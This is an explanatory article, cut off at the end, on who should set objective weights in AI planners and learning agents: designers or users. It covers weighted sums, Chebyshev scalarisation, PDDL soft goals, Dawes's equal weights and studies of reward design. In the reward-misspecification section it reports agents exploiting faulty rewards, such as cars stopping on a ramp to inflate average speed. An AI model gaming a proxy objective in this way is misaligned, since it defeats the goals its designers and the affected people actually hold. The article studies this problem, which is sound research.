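# Human-set versus hand-coded objective weights in AI planning and optimisation

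## Objective functions, weights and the question about who should set them

An automated planner is a program that searches through possible courses of action and returns the one that scores best on a formula called the objective function. Delivery companies use planners to assign orders to couriers, mobile robots use them to find a path across a room, and researchers have built them to divide surveillance work among unmanned aircraft and boats. The objective function usually has to cover several competing goals. For example, a drone that stays with one target is not searching new ground, and a courier company that cuts its costs may keep its customers waiting. The objective function therefore contains objective weights, which are numbers that set how much each goal counts relative to the others.

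Designers can fix the weights in an objective function before anyone uses the system. These are called hand-coded weights. Human-set weights are those that a user, an operator or an affected group chooses for the task at hand. Algorithms can also infer weights from people's choices, or search for the weights that do best on some further test. Whoever sets it, a weight does less inside a planner than its name suggests.

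### From several goals to one score

The commonest objective function is the weighted sum. For a candidate plan x it reads

V(x) = w₁v₁(x) + w₂v₂(x) + … + wₙvₙ(x) = Σ wᵢvᵢ(x)

where vᵢ(x) is the plan's score on goal i and wᵢ is the weight of that goal. By convention the weights are positive and add up to 1, so a weight of 0.7 on one of two goals leaves 0.3 for the other. The planner looks for the plan with the highest V. (Many engineering papers score costs instead and look for the lowest total. The logic is the same upside down.)

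The scores need a common scale before the weights mean anything. Suppose a surveillance planner scores plans on area coverage (the fraction of the map that the vehicles search) and target tracking (the fraction of known targets that they follow). If a programmer converts only the tracking score to a percentage, a plan that follows nine targets in ten scores 90 for tracking instead of 0.9, so tracking counts a hundred times as much as before. An operator who then sets weights of 0.9 on coverage and 0.1 on tracking, meaning to favour coverage heavily, actually makes tracking count about eleven times as much as coverage.

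The standard way to put goals on a common scale is normalisation. *Survey of multi-objective optimization methods for engineering* (Marler and Arora, 2004) recommends one version as the most robust approach, which subtracts the worst value from the raw value and then divides by the distance between worst and best.

vᵢ(x) = (raw value − worst value) / (best value − worst value)

Every goal then runs from roughly 0 to 1, but somebody still has to decide what counts as worst. Marler and Arora list several options, including the goal's worst value across the plans that are each best for one goal, the absolute limit if one exists, and an engineer's estimate. This choice sets the goal's range, and halving the range doubles the effect of the goal's weight. A planner therefore cannot follow "coverage matters twice as much as tracking" until the speaker specifies the range for each. *ParetoChat* (Ceyhan,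 2026), a paper from the delivery company Just Eat Takeaway, gives this as one reason why business users find weights hard to interpret even when they are willing to supply them.

### A plan that no weights can choose

The table below compares three surveillance plans to show what weights can do. The middle columns give each plan's weighted sum at three settings of the coverage weight, with the rest of the weight on tracking. The last column gives each plan's largest shortfall from 0.9, the best score any of the three plans reaches on either goal.

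| Plan | Coverage | Tracking | V at weight 0.7 | V at weight 0.5 | V at weight 0.3 | Largest shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.41 | 0.7 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.4 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.41 | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.7 |

If w is the coverage weight, plan A scores 0.2 + 0.7w, plan C scores 0.9 − 0.7w, and plan B always scores 0.5. The planner returns A when w is above 0.5 and C when it is below, and A and C tie at 0.55 when w is exactly 0.5. It never returns B, because A scores higher than B whenever w exceeds 3/7, C scores higher than B whenever w is under 4/7, and these overlapping ranges cover every value of w.

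A plan is Pareto-optimal when it can't be improved on one goal without losing on another. B is still Pareto-optimal, because moving to A would worsen tracking and moving to C would worsen coverage. Optimising a weighted sum with positive weights always gives a Pareto-optimal plan, but some Pareto-optimal plans can't be selected this way, whatever the weights.

The reason is visible on a graph of the plans with coverage on one axis and tracking on the other. A set of weights corresponds to a straight line with a certain tilt, and maximising the weighted sum means pushing that line outward until it touches the last available plan. Changing the weights changes only the tilt. The straight line from A to C passes through (0.55, 0.55), and B sits just inside it, so the moving line touches A or C last, whatever its tilt. If B had scored (0.6, 0.6), it would have been outside the line from A to C,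 and any coverage weight between 3/7 and 4/7 would have picked it. The set of Pareto-optimal plans, called the Pareto front, is non-convex where it dents inward, as it does at B. The textbook *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (2024) warns that weighted sums tend towards extreme solutions on such fronts, which makes them risky when nobody knows the shape of the front beforehand.

Marler and Arora call non-convex Pareto fronts relatively uncommon, but their survey covers problems with continuous variables, such as the thickness of a beam. Planners often choose among separate routes or assignments, and Ceyhan names discrete problems alongside non-convex ones as places where a weighted sum can miss Pareto-optimal solutions. This can happen even in ordinary robot navigation. In *Scalarizing Multi-Objective Robot Planning Problems using Weighted Maximization*, Wilde, Smith and Alonso-Mora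 (2023) computed paths for a robot around two fixed obstacles, balancing a short path against distance from the obstacles. Weighted sums found only a small part of the Pareto front. Varying the weights more finely did not help, because no weights produce the intermediate paths. A front can become non-convex in this way as soon as a robot has more than one way round an obstacle.

### The Chebyshev form

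A different formula does find B. Instead of adding up scores, the planner can measure how far each plan falls short of an ideal point on each goal, multiply each shortfall by its weight, and choose the plan whose largest weighted shortfall is smallest:

minimise over x: maxᵢ wᵢ(zᵢ − vᵢ(x))

Here zᵢ is the ideal score on goal i. This is Chebyshev scalarisation, also known as the weighted maximum or min-max method. (Scalarisation means turning several scores into one.) In the example the ideal point is (0.9, 0.9), which no single plan attains. With equal weights, the planner returns B, because B falls short by only 0.4 on each goal, while A falls short by 0.7 on tracking and C by 0.7 on coverage. A coverage weight above 7/11 selects A, and one below 4/11 selects C. In general, every Pareto-optimal plan has some weights under which the Chebyshev form selects it.

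The weights do not carry over from one formula to the other. A coverage weight of 0.6 selects A under the weighted sum and B under the Chebyshev form. In the weighted sum, the weights set a fixed exchange rate between points of tracking and points of coverage, whatever the level of either. In the Chebyshev form, they set how much a shortfall on one goal matters relative to a shortfall on the other, and only the worst weighted shortfall counts. The designer's choice of formula therefore determines what a person is setting when they move a slider marked "coverage".

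A formula that counts only the worst shortfall can fail to distinguish a better plan from a worse one. For example, a new plan that scores (0.5, 0.6) beats B outright, but its largest shortfall under equal weights is still 0.4, so the formula ranks the two equally. Wilde and colleagues add a very small multiple of the total across all goals, which breaks such ties in favour of the better plan.

The larger drawback of the weighted maximum is computation. Wilde and colleagues proved that finding the best path through a network under it is NP-hard, meaning that nobody knows a method guaranteed to solve every large case in reasonable time, while the weighted-sum version stays tractable. (For planners that work with continuous motion, the two are about equally difficult.) Kalavadia, Dutta and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multi-Objective Planning with Weighted Maximization using Large Neighbourhood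 Search*, cut the running time by a factor of ten to a hundred, at comparable solution quality, with a heuristic that repeatedly removes a stretch of the path and replans it. They also showed that, with n goals and the same weights, a weighted-sum plan can have a largest weighted cost up to n times that of the best plan under the weighted maximum. In the surveillance example, with shortfalls as the costs, the ratio is 0.7 to 0.4, or 1.75, close to the limit of 2. Finding the weights that make a weighted sum the best possible substitute is itself NP-hard, so choosing better weights is not an easy solution.

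The weighted sum is still used because it is simple. *Divide and Learn* (2026), which presents a method for large combinatorial problems, uses weighted sums for its routing and packing benchmarks and the Chebyshev form only for a hardware-design problem with four goals, where non-convex trade-offs are common. The Chebyshev form is not right for everyone, either. Someone who would trade coverage for tracking at a constant rate should prefer A or C to B, so the weighted sum gives that person the right answer, and missing B is a fault only for someone who wants B.

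### Before, during or after the search

Preferences can enter at three times, and Marler and Arora sort the field's methods accordingly. When people state preferences before the search, they put numbers on their opinions without having seen any plans, and the planner returns one answer. When they state them afterwards, the planner first computes a range of Pareto-optimal plans and a person picks one. Somebody comparing A, B and C side by side can choose B without needing a weight or a formula that could have found it. With many goals, however, the full set of Pareto-optimal plans may take a lot of computation and be too long to read.

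Interactive methods fall between these. A person reacts to a candidate plan, and the planner searches again. In Ceyhan's system, a user asks in ordinary language for, say, a cheaper solution. A language model translates the request into weights or other settings, the solver returns a new plan, and the user responds to it. Some interactive methods ask for target levels on each goal instead of weights, on the theory that people find "at least 60 percent coverage" easier to say than a weight of "0.6".

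The best time to set the weights for a task depends on what can be known beforehand. *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making* (2019), a survey of planning and learning with several goals, distinguishes three situations. If the user's preferences are stated exactly before planning, a single formula is enough in principle. If the preferences are still uncertain, fixing a formula early is undesirable. If nobody will ever write the preferences down explicitly, fixing one early is impossible. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) similarly recommends computing one policy when preferences are fully known and unlikely to change, and several when they are unknown or may shift.

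"During" is ambiguous, because a person may step in while the planner is still working on one problem, as Ceyhan's users do, or while the vehicles are carrying out an earlier plan. Clare, Cummings and colleagues (2012) studied the second case in *Operator Objective Function Guidance for a Real-Time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling Algorithm*, where operators could reweight a planner in the middle of a simulated mission. The weights were set before each search for a new plan, but they changed over the mission. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) describes such weights as dynamic rather than unknown. The planner may not yet have the weights that will apply when its plan takes effect.

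### Three things that look alike

The objective function is what the planner maximises, and the outcome measure is what somebody uses to judge the results afterwards, but neither is the same as what people want.

The planner that Clare and colleagues used could score plans on five quantities: area coverage, search tasks, target tracking, destruction of hostile targets, and fuel efficiency. The researchers judged overall mission performance by the percentage of the area covered, the percentage of targets found, the share of time that vehicles tracked them, and the number of hostile targets destroyed. Their measures left out fuel efficiency and included targets found, which the planner did not score. The two also measured tracking differently, since the planner counted targets that a schedule assigned to vehicles and the researchers measured the time vehicles actually spent on targets. A planner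 can therefore score perfectly on its own objective function and still perform poorly on the researchers' measures.

What people want can differ from the objectives they are given. Clare and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Forest and colleagues, in which six people planned missions for unmanned aircraft. The instructions encouraged them to maximise target value and minimise mission time. By those two measures, the best plans came from an interface that did not let participants change the objective function. In discussions afterwards, participants confirmed that they had applied their own risk tolerances and considered more than value and time. Control over the weights therefore looks like a handicap when plans are judged by value and time, but it may not have been one by the participants' own criteria. An experiment with six people cannot settle which reading is right.

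Marler and Arora make the same distinction in the terms of decision theory. They call the preferences in a person's mind the preference function and the formula meant to model them the utility function, and they note that people usually cannot write down the preference function. Constant weights model it only crudely. An operator might give up a lot of tracking for more coverage while most of the map is unsearched, but almost none once the vehicles have seen nine tenths of it. To model such preferences accurately, the weights would have to change with the scores.

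Ceyhan adds a limit that applies to whoever chooses the formulas and weights. Even with the best choice among those available, the resulting plan cannot be worth more to that person than the best feasible plan, and it is worth less whenever the formulas cannot reach that plan. An operator who wants B can never get it by adjusting only the two weights of a weighted sum, and neither can a designer or a tuning algorithm, however long it runs.

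### Who chooses, when, and knowing what

The labels "human-set" and "hand-coded" are therefore slightly misleading, because hand-coded weights are a human choice too. Someone decided, for example, that tracking should count for 0.3. Wilde and colleagues observe that weights in robotics are often tuning parameters that need careful calibration, and a person usually does the calibrating. Designers also choose the list of goals, the ranges and the formula, even when users set the weights. The two approaches differ in who sets the weights, when, and with what information. A designer may have months and a simulator but must guess at the mission, while an operator sees the mission as it unfolds but may have only seconds to set the weights.

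Clare and colleagues found no significant difference in overall mission performance between operators who could change the weights and operators who could not. They closed by asking whether people who adjust a planner's weights merely set them better than the designers did, or whether their adjustments can make the system perform better than it could on its own.

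## The case for weights fixed in advance by designers

In their question, Clare and colleagues assume that operators might find something to correct. People who favour hand-coded weights reply that a careful designer leaves little to correct, and that letting operators change the weights has drawbacks.

The biggest drawback of letting operators change the weights is that the planner becomes harder to test. With fixed weights, a team can run the planner through thousands of simulated missions before anyone relies on it, and the system it tests is the one people will use. If operators can adjust the weights in steps of 0.1, a planner with five goals and weights that sum to 1 has 1,001 possible settings to test, without counting the order in which an operator might switch between them.

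Fixed weights also make behaviour repeatable. An investigator can rerun a failed mission and get the same plan, provided the search involves no randomness, and operators can learn what to expect. Operators also don't have to set the weights themselves, which matters most when a mission is going badly and nobody has time to decide how much each goal should count.

Letting users set the weights also allows dishonesty, because someone who already favours a plan can look for weights that rank it first. In the surveillance example, a commander who wants plan A only has to raise the coverage weight from 0.49 to 0.51, and the result still looks like an impartial calculation. The commander can't do this if the designers fixed the weights before anyone saw the plans.

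### A flood planner with four fixed weights

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Entropy-Constrained Strategy Optimization in Urban Floods*, defend fixed weights for a system that directs traffic in a flooded city. Language models write the dispatch strategies, a simulation of buses and residents carries them out, and the system scores the results on a weighted sum that it tries to keep low:

J = 0.3f + 0.3t + 0.2c + 0.2(1 − r)

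Here f is flood risk, t is traffic congestion, c is the share of trips that people cancel, and r is the share that arrive. The team chose the weights by grid search, trying evenly spaced combinations in preliminary simulations and keeping the best. They argue that changing the weights in real time would add instability and computation, and that the city's priorities are clear enough to settle beforehand. They also report that the system's relative performance held up when the weights changed slightly.

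They argue for fixed weights but did not test them against changing ones. They compared the system against no planning, static rules, a reinforcement-learning method and versions of itself that lacked one module. In the main text, they also describe the weights as adapting to recent performance, which contradicts their defence of fixed weights in the appendix.

The weights don't quite match the stated priorities, either. Ji and colleagues write that flood risk and reliable trips consistently outweigh traffic, yet flood risk and congestion both get a weight of 0.3. The flood term may also have no effect on how strategies rank. It measures water depth, which in their simulation depends on the rain and not on the dispatcher, so at any given moment it adds the same amount to every strategy's score. Cutting its weight to 0.03 would leave the ranking unchanged as long as the other three weights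 kept their proportions, though it could still affect when the system replans. But an outsider can work all this out from a formula and four published numbers, which is a point in favour of fixing weights in advance.

### How designers code priorities

The flood planner uses priority ratios, with its four goals counting 3 to 3 to 2 to 2.

A penalty term subtracts a set amount from a plan's score whenever something bad happens, such as a collision. The planner will still choose a plan that includes a collision if that plan gains more than the penalty on other objectives. The size of the penalty therefore determines how much gain outweighs a collision, whether or not the designer thinks of it as a trade-off.

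Strict ranking removes the exchange rate between goals. The planner compares plans on the most important goal and uses the next goal only to break ties. If coverage comes first, a plan that scores 0.91 on coverage and 0 on tracking beats plan A, which scores 0.9 and 0.2. Ordinary weights can produce the same ranking when scores move in steps. Suppose coverage scores move in steps of 0.1 and tracking scores run from 0 to 1. If the coverage weight is more than ten times the tracking weight, the smallest gain in coverage outweighs any loss in tracking.

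Designers can also attach weights to individual goals in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), a standard notation for describing planning problems to a solver. In earlier versions a plan had to meet every goal to count as valid. Gerevini and Long (2006), in *Preferences and Soft Constraints in PDDL3*, proposed an extension with soft goals, which a plan may miss at a price. As Green, in *PDDL 3.0*, explains, the designer states a cost for missing each one. The online reference Planning.wiki gives the example of a delivery that should visit London before Glasgow, with a lorry that should end the day at its depot. Written out as a full metric, it reads:

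```
(:metric minimize
   (+ (* 10 (is-violated visitLDNthenGLS))
      (* 5  (is-violated lorryEndsAtDepot))))
```

The expression "is-violated" counts how often a plan misses the soft goal. Missing the London-then-Glasgow order adds a penalty of 10 and leaving the lorry elsewhere adds 5, so a planner that can't satisfy both goals will leave the lorry elsewhere.

Penalties for repeated violations add up, so the weights do not form the strict ranking they appear to. According to Planning.wiki, a plan can violate some preferences several times, depending on how the designer defines them. If the depot rule covers three lorries, leaving all three away from the depot adds a penalty of 15, and the planner will give up the London-then-Glasgow order to bring them back. A designer who meant that order to take priority has to consider total penalties as well as single weights.

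### Dawes and equal weights

Getting the weights exactly right may matter less than these examples suggest. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, the psychologist Robyn Dawes (1979) argued that equal or roughly chosen weights often predict nearly as well as weights fitted statistically to data, and sometimes better. He studied prediction problems, such as estimating a graduate student's grades from test scores and earlier marks. The table gives the correlation between each kind of prediction and the actual outcome, where 1 would be perfect.

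| Prediction | Human judges | Equal weights | Fitted weights on fresh data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis, 861 patients | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| First-year grades, 90 students | 0.33 and 0.37 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later faculty ratings, 111 students | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Dawes lists the grades as two studies because two groups of judges made the predictions, but the students and predictors were the same. Equal weights therefore beat fitted weights in two of the three data sets. Even random weights, constrained only to have the correct sign for each predictor, averaged 0.51 on the grades.

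Fitted weights can do worse than equal ones because they pick up chance patterns in the sample. Dawes suggests that a statistician may need as many as 15 or 20 observations per predictor before fitted weights do better. They did better on the psychiatric data, which had 78 patients per predictor, but worse on the grades data, which had only nine students per predictor. Dawes also says the problem has a "flat maximum", meaning that weights anywhere near the best ones give almost the same output.

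He also found that people's own weights, applied consistently, predicted better than the same people judging case by case. Researchers can estimate a judge's weights by fitting a formula to the judge's past predictions, then use that formula to make the predictions instead. When 80 students at the University of Illinois predicted other students' grades, each student's formula outperformed the student. The average correlation between predicted and actual grades was 0.33 for the students and 0.50 for their formulas. If operators who reweight a planner in the middle of a mission are similarly inconsistent, keeping the weights fixed would help even if the operators had chosen them.

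### When goals conflict

Dawes states that the scores must share a common scale, the designer must know whether higher or lower values of each predictor are better, and the predictors must not be negatively correlated. Planning problems usually violate the last of these conditions.

His own illustration shows why this matters. Take two standardised scores X and Y, and compare a formula that doubles the weight on Y with one that doubles the weight on X. If ρ is the correlation between X and Y, the two formulas correlate with each other at

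(4 + 5ρ) / (5 + 4ρ)

Dawes gives a correlation of 0.80 between the two formulas when the scores are uncorrelated. If the scores correlate at ρ = 0.5, this rises to 0.93, so the choice of weights hardly matters. It drops to 0.50 at ρ = −0.5 and to zero at ρ = −0.8. When ρ is below −0.8, the two formulas tend to rank things in opposite orders.

When a planner chooses among Pareto-optimal plans with two goals, any gain on one goal means a loss on the other, unlike students' test scores, which tend to rise together. Across surveillance plans A, B and C, coverage and tracking correlate at −0.99. Switching the double weight from coverage to tracking reverses the plans' ranking, and equal weights leave A and C tied.

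Planning weights also often can't be checked against outcomes the way predictions can. Dawes could compare his formulas with the grades that students later got, but there is no record of the correct weighting of coverage against tracking. He did describe one case where the weights couldn't be checked. In 1974 the Denver police wanted to replace their standard bullet with a hollow-point one, and the American Civil Liberties Union and others objected. Each side argued for or against particular bullets and brought its own ballistics experts. The researchers Hammond and Adelman asked policymakers what a bullet should accomplish, and separately asked ballistics experts to rate the bullets on each goal. The policymakers' three goals were stopping a person from firing back, avoiding serious injury and avoiding harm to bystanders. They couldn't agree on weights, so Hammond and Adelman proposed equal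 ones. The highest-scoring bullet had more stopping power than the standard bullet and was less likely to injure, and the city council accepted it.

This example supports settling priorities separately from the options more strongly than it supports equal weights. The winning bullet improved on the standard one on every goal, so any positive weights would have ranked it higher. The ratings for injury and bystander harm were also almost identical, so three equal weights gave harm about two thirds of the total. Dawes adds in a footnote that only eight bullets were Pareto-optimal and that any weighting rule would have picked one of them, so finding those eight mattered more than choosing the weights.

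### Rewards that put a crash above staying parked

The best evidence on how well designers set weights in practice comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program (the agent) learns by trial and error to maximise its total reward, a numerical score. The reward function serves as the objective function, and Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, treat it as equivalent to a planner's cost function with the sign reversed. They reviewed 19 publications on agents that learn to drive and studied ten closely, mostly by writing to the researchers for details.

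The simplest test compared a car that drives halfway to its destination and crashes with a car that never leaves its parking space. Scores could be calculated for nine of the ten reward functions, and seven of those nine gave the crash the higher score.

A harder test asked how often a car could crash before the reward function rated staying parked as the better choice. The method is to find the success rate p at which driving and parking score the same:

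G(parked) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

where G is a trip's total reward. Suppose a successful trip earns 100, parking earns 0 and a crash earns −50. The two sides are equal at p = 1/3, so this objective favours driving as long as more than one trip in three succeeds. To demand fewer than one crash in 100,000 trips, the designer would have to set the crash at about minus ten million. A penalty of 50 may look severe next to a reward of 100, but it allows an absurd amount of crashing.

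Knox and colleagues roughly estimated how often drunk American drivers aged 16 or 17 crash. A car that crashed 2,000 times as often would still have been acceptable under the most cautious of the nine reward functions. One of the nine came from a racing game, and Knox and colleagues say that real-world safety standards should not apply to it. Low collision penalties are partly excusable because an agent that faces a huge penalty early in training may learn never to move. Knox and colleagues answer that designers could start with a low penalty and raise it to its true value as the driving improves.

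Eight research teams described how they had arrived at their rewards. All eight had written a weighted sum, then adjusted the weights or the list of goals by trial and error until they liked how the agent drove. This weakens the argument from honesty, which forbids the commander to do the same thing. The designers may have had better motives and more time than a commander, but they still chose the weights by looking at the behaviour, even if they fixed them afterwards.

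### Thirty experts and a grid

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 practitioners and found that 92 percent had used trial and error for their latest reward function. They then gave 30 people an hour each to design a reward for a small grid world. The agent had to avoid hunger for as many steps as possible, but it could eat only when it wasn't thirsty, and food and water were in different corners. The reward consisted of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

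Twenty-five of the 30 participants wrote numbers that worked when food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 14 wrote numbers that still worked when the corners were opposite. One participant gave 0.3 points per step for being hungry but not thirsty, reasoning that this state was better than being both hungry and thirsty. The best behaviour under those numbers was to stand at the water and drink forever. The participant made the same mistake as in the lorry example, ranking the states sensibly one at a time but overlooking that the reward adds up over time. Most participants worked in this way.

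Booth and colleagues also found that rewards suited to one learning set-up did badly in another. They ranked 5,196 reward functions by how well the agents did. When they changed the learning rate or the discount factor (how much later rewards count relative to immediate ones), the new ranking was almost unrelated to the old one, with rank correlations between 0.04 and 0.12. Of the 22 participants who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easy layout, 15 had earlier tried a reward that did clearly better than the one they submitted with at least one standard algorithm.

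An exact planner has no learning rate, so the sensitivity to learning rates matters less there. The failures in the harder layout still apply to exact planners, because Booth and colleagues checked them by directly computing the best behaviour under each participant's numbers, without any learning. But the study used a single toy problem, and its "experts" included seven undergraduates. Participants could qualify as experts by passing a course that covered reinforcement learning in depth.

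### Wrong weights and wrong goals

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) introduced the errors deliberately in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They wrote nine faulty rewards for four simulations (highway traffic, a COVID response, blood-glucose control and an Atari game), trained agents on them, and judged the results by a separate "true reward". In the main test, they made the agents' neural networks between a hundred and ten thousand times larger to see what a more capable optimiser would do with a faulty objective.

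Five of the nine faulty rewards led to worse true results as the agents became more capable, and in four of those the decline was sudden. In one traffic simulation, the researchers rewarded a high average speed instead of a short average commute. Agents with small networks merged onto the highway and slowed the other cars a little. Agents with large networks stopped on the ramp, which left their passengers stuck but raised the average speed, because the more numerous cars on the highway didn't have to slow down.

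A reward that uses speed in place of commute time has the wrong goal. Four of the nine rewards had the right goals but the wrong weights, and only one of these, which penalised lane changes too lightly, caused harm as the networks grew. The other five had the wrong goals or measured their goals in too narrow an area, and four of them caused harm. This fits Dawes's view that choosing what to look at matters more than choosing the weights. However, Pan and colleagues decided how wrong to make each weight, so the counts are weak evidence of how often real designers' errors cause harm. A misweighted reward in the Atari game also showed no harm in the test of network size but caused harm when they trained the agent for longer.

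The Atari result complicates the argument from testing. Early in training, the faulty reward and the true reward rose together, and a designer who stopped there would have approved the weights. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) models the same process in rewards learned from human preferences. It treats the reward as a mixture of what people want and a spurious feature that also earns points. Stronger optimisation then pushes towards outcomes with high reward, which people may not approve of. A test of fixed weights therefore holds only for the planner used in the test, and engineers who install a better search algorithm need to test the old weights again.

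### The reply that the coding was careless

Defenders of fixed weights can accept all these findings and blame the designers. None of the three studies had users set the weights, so none shows that users would do better. A passenger choosing a collision penalty would have to do the same arithmetic as the driving researchers, probably with less training.

Many of the faults were also easy to find. Anyone can compare a crash with a parked car on paper before training. Knox and colleagues offer eight such checks, including whether the reward leaves out something people care about and whether it counts the same thing twice. The flood planner may fail the check for double counting, since a cancelled trip is also a trip that doesn't arrive. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) automated part of this checking by searching for situations in which a draft reward would lead to bad behaviour, so that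 the designer could revise it. One such situation was a nearly empty road with two other vehicles, where the car crashed. The method recovered good rewards faster than showing designers random or difficult-looking situations, although the designers in the experiment were simulated.

Carelessness doesn't explain everything, though. Booth's participants knew exactly what the agent should achieve, could test their ideas immediately and stood to win a bonus, yet more than half submitted numbers that failed in some layouts. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found that autonomous-driving researchers were still giving too little attention to reward design, and warned that the same limitations apply to objective functions in modular driving software.

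Later work has concentrated on helping designers check and revise their reward functions. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) introduced a measure of how closely a reward function's ranking of possible behaviours matches a stakeholder's own ranking. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) extends this research from tuning rewards to learning them, and *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) is about repeated revision. The 2025 measure makes hand-coding more careful, but it relies on stakeholders' stated preferences, so the designer no longer chooses the weights alone. It can also mislead the designer if those stated preferences don't reflect what the stakeholders really believe.

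Some of the difficulty would remain even if the coding were perfect. Knox and colleagues point out that the right reward for driving depends on the passengers, the people nearby and the customs of the region, and that the ideal might be many reward functions, or one that takes the context as an input. Designers can write a rule in advance that adjusts the weights to the context, with one set for city streets in rain and another for an empty motorway, and test it like any other. But the rule can't cover a change that nobody foresaw, or a user whose priorities differ from the designers' guess.

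## The case for weights set by the people who use the planner

Supporters of human-set weights argue that no rule written in advance can cover every situation. They say priorities change during a task, users know things the designers didn't, and a coded objective function always leaves out part of what matters.

### What designers can't know in advance

Clare and colleagues changed the operators' priorities during one of their simulated missions. For the first five minutes, operators had to cover as much area as possible and treat tracking as a low priority. From the tenth minute they had to track every target closely, with saving fuel as the second priority, and in the last five minutes they had to destroy all hostile targets. Weights that suited the opening orders would have been wrong ten minutes later. But the researchers had written all the orders beforehand, so a designer with the same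 list could have coded a set of weights for each period. In *The Impact of Human–Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control*, Cummings, How and colleagues describe the harder case, in which planners can fail to respond to unexpected events and operators can contribute their own reasoning and experience.

Users may also know facts that the planner lacks. Kirkpatrick, Dilkina and Havens (2005), in *A Framework for Designing and Evaluating Mixed-Initiative Optimization Systems*, give several reasons why a model omits something important. The modellers may forget it until they see a "solution" that violates it, the notation may be unable to express it, or it may be so specific that coding every variant would be impractical. The paper suggests that every field of application may have such gaps, and its remedy is to let the operator add a constraint and ask for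 a new solution. This is different from changing a weight. If a dispatcher knows that a bridge is closed, adjusting the weights on distance and delivery time won't guarantee that the planner avoids it.

Scheduling for the US Air Force's satellite control network shows why goals can be as hard to code as facts. *Trading Places* (Barbulescu, Howe and colleagues, 2004) explains that the network receives more requests than it can serve, so any schedule has to leave some out. Clare and colleagues describe a scheduler, built for this network by Howe and colleagues, that recommended schedules even when none could satisfy every constraint. The user picked the best one, corrected its mistakes and made room for emergency requests. Howe and colleagues argued that a person's full objective function is hard to code beforehand, because people probably judge schedules in nonlinear ways and because the algorithm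 lacks some of the information it needs.

As an example of what "nonlinear" means here, suppose that missing one contact with a satellite is a nuisance but missing two in a row means losing track of it. A weighted sum that adds a penalty of 5 for each missed contact adds 10 for two, whether or not they are consecutive. A designer could add a term for consecutive misses, but only after thinking of it, while a user who sees the schedule can object to it without a formula.

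Howe's users, though, chose and edited schedules rather than setting weights. *Mixed-Initiative Planning in MAPGEN*, by Bresina, Jónsson and colleagues, describes how NASA's staff also worked on the plan itself when they used an automated planner to draw up daily activities for the Mars rovers Spirit and Opportunity. These cases support giving people control over the plan, but they leave open whether weights are the best means of control.

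### Show a plan, change the weights, solve again

In interactive optimisation, the system solves the problem with starting weights and shows the person the plan and its score on each goal. The person raises the weight of any goal on which they think the plan scores too low. The system then solves the problem again, and this repeats until the person accepts a plan or runs out of time.

This is easier than choosing weights in the abstract, because the operator only has to judge the plan on the screen. It also partly answers the objection that constant weights are a crude model of what people want. The operator can change the weights as the mission goes on, so each set only has to be right for the planner's current choices.

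The process can fail, for example, when the planner is choosing among surveillance plans A (0.9 on coverage and 0.2 on tracking), B (0.5 on both) and C (0.2 on coverage and 0.9 on tracking). An operator who gets A and wants more tracking sees no change until the coverage weight drops below 0.5, when the planner switches to C and coverage falls to 0.2. The operator can keep adjusting the weights back and forth without ever seeing B.

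With target levels, the operator could ask for the highest coverage among plans that score at least 0.4 on tracking. That rules out A, so the planner returns B. Unlike a weight, a target also means something by itself, which may suit the way operators think. Clare and colleagues report that Hanson and colleagues found that operators planning routes for unmanned aircraft thought more about overall goals and tactics than about numerical optimisation.

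Target levels have their own faults. If the operator asks for at least 0.6 on both goals, no plan qualifies, and the system has to help the operator decide which target to relax. A low target can also make the planner miss a better trade-off. Suppose a fourth plan scored 0.89 on coverage and 0.6 on tracking. A planner that maximises coverage with tracking of at least 0.2 would return A, giving up 0.4 of tracking for 0.01 of coverage. A weighted sum with equal weights would pick the fourth plan.

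### Offering several different plans

A planner can also offer users a short list of plans instead of asking them for numbers. In *Planning with Partial Preference Models*, Nguyen, Do and colleagues (2011) studied how to choose that list. They argue that users find exact trade-offs hard to state but can often say which goal matters more. A business traveller, for example, may care more about a flight's length than its price. They aim for the list most likely to include the plan the user prefers.

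If the planner knows nothing about the user's preferences, Nguyen and colleagues make the plans on the list as different from each other as possible. They measure difference by the actions in each plan, the states it passes through, or the causal links between actions (which action produces something a later one needs). They assume that a user is more likely to prefer one plan to another when the plans differ in these ways, so a varied list has a better chance of including one the user likes.

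If the weights are roughly known, the planner can represent them as a probability distribution and look for a list of plans that does well across it. Nguyen and colleagues use a measure called Integrated Convex Preference, which averages the value of the best plan on the list over the possible weights. In the surveillance example, if every coverage weight from 0 to 1 is equally likely, a list with only A averages 0.55 and a list with A and C averages 0.725. Adding B leaves the average at 0.725, because B is never the best plan under a weighted sum. The measure therefore doesn't reward including B, the compromise that some users want, though a list chosen for variety might include it.

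Lists also work best when the user has time to read them. They can be combined with the interactive process, since Nguyen and colleagues suggest treating all weights as equally likely at first and improving the estimate as the user responds.

### A drill that changes layers

Geosteering is an example of changing weights in the middle of an operation. A drilling team adjusts the path of an oil well as measurements near the drill bit reveal the surrounding rock. *A Decision Support System for Multi-target Geosteering* (Alyaev, Suter and colleagues, 2019) presents a planner for this job. The planner normally keeps a hundred possible models of the rock layers and updates them with each measurement. It then recommends either stopping or drilling the next stretch of about 29 metres that leads to the best average value across the models. Its objective function is a weighted sum whose weights don't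 have to add up to 1. A weight of 1 gives a goal the value estimated before drilling, and a weight of 0 ignores it.

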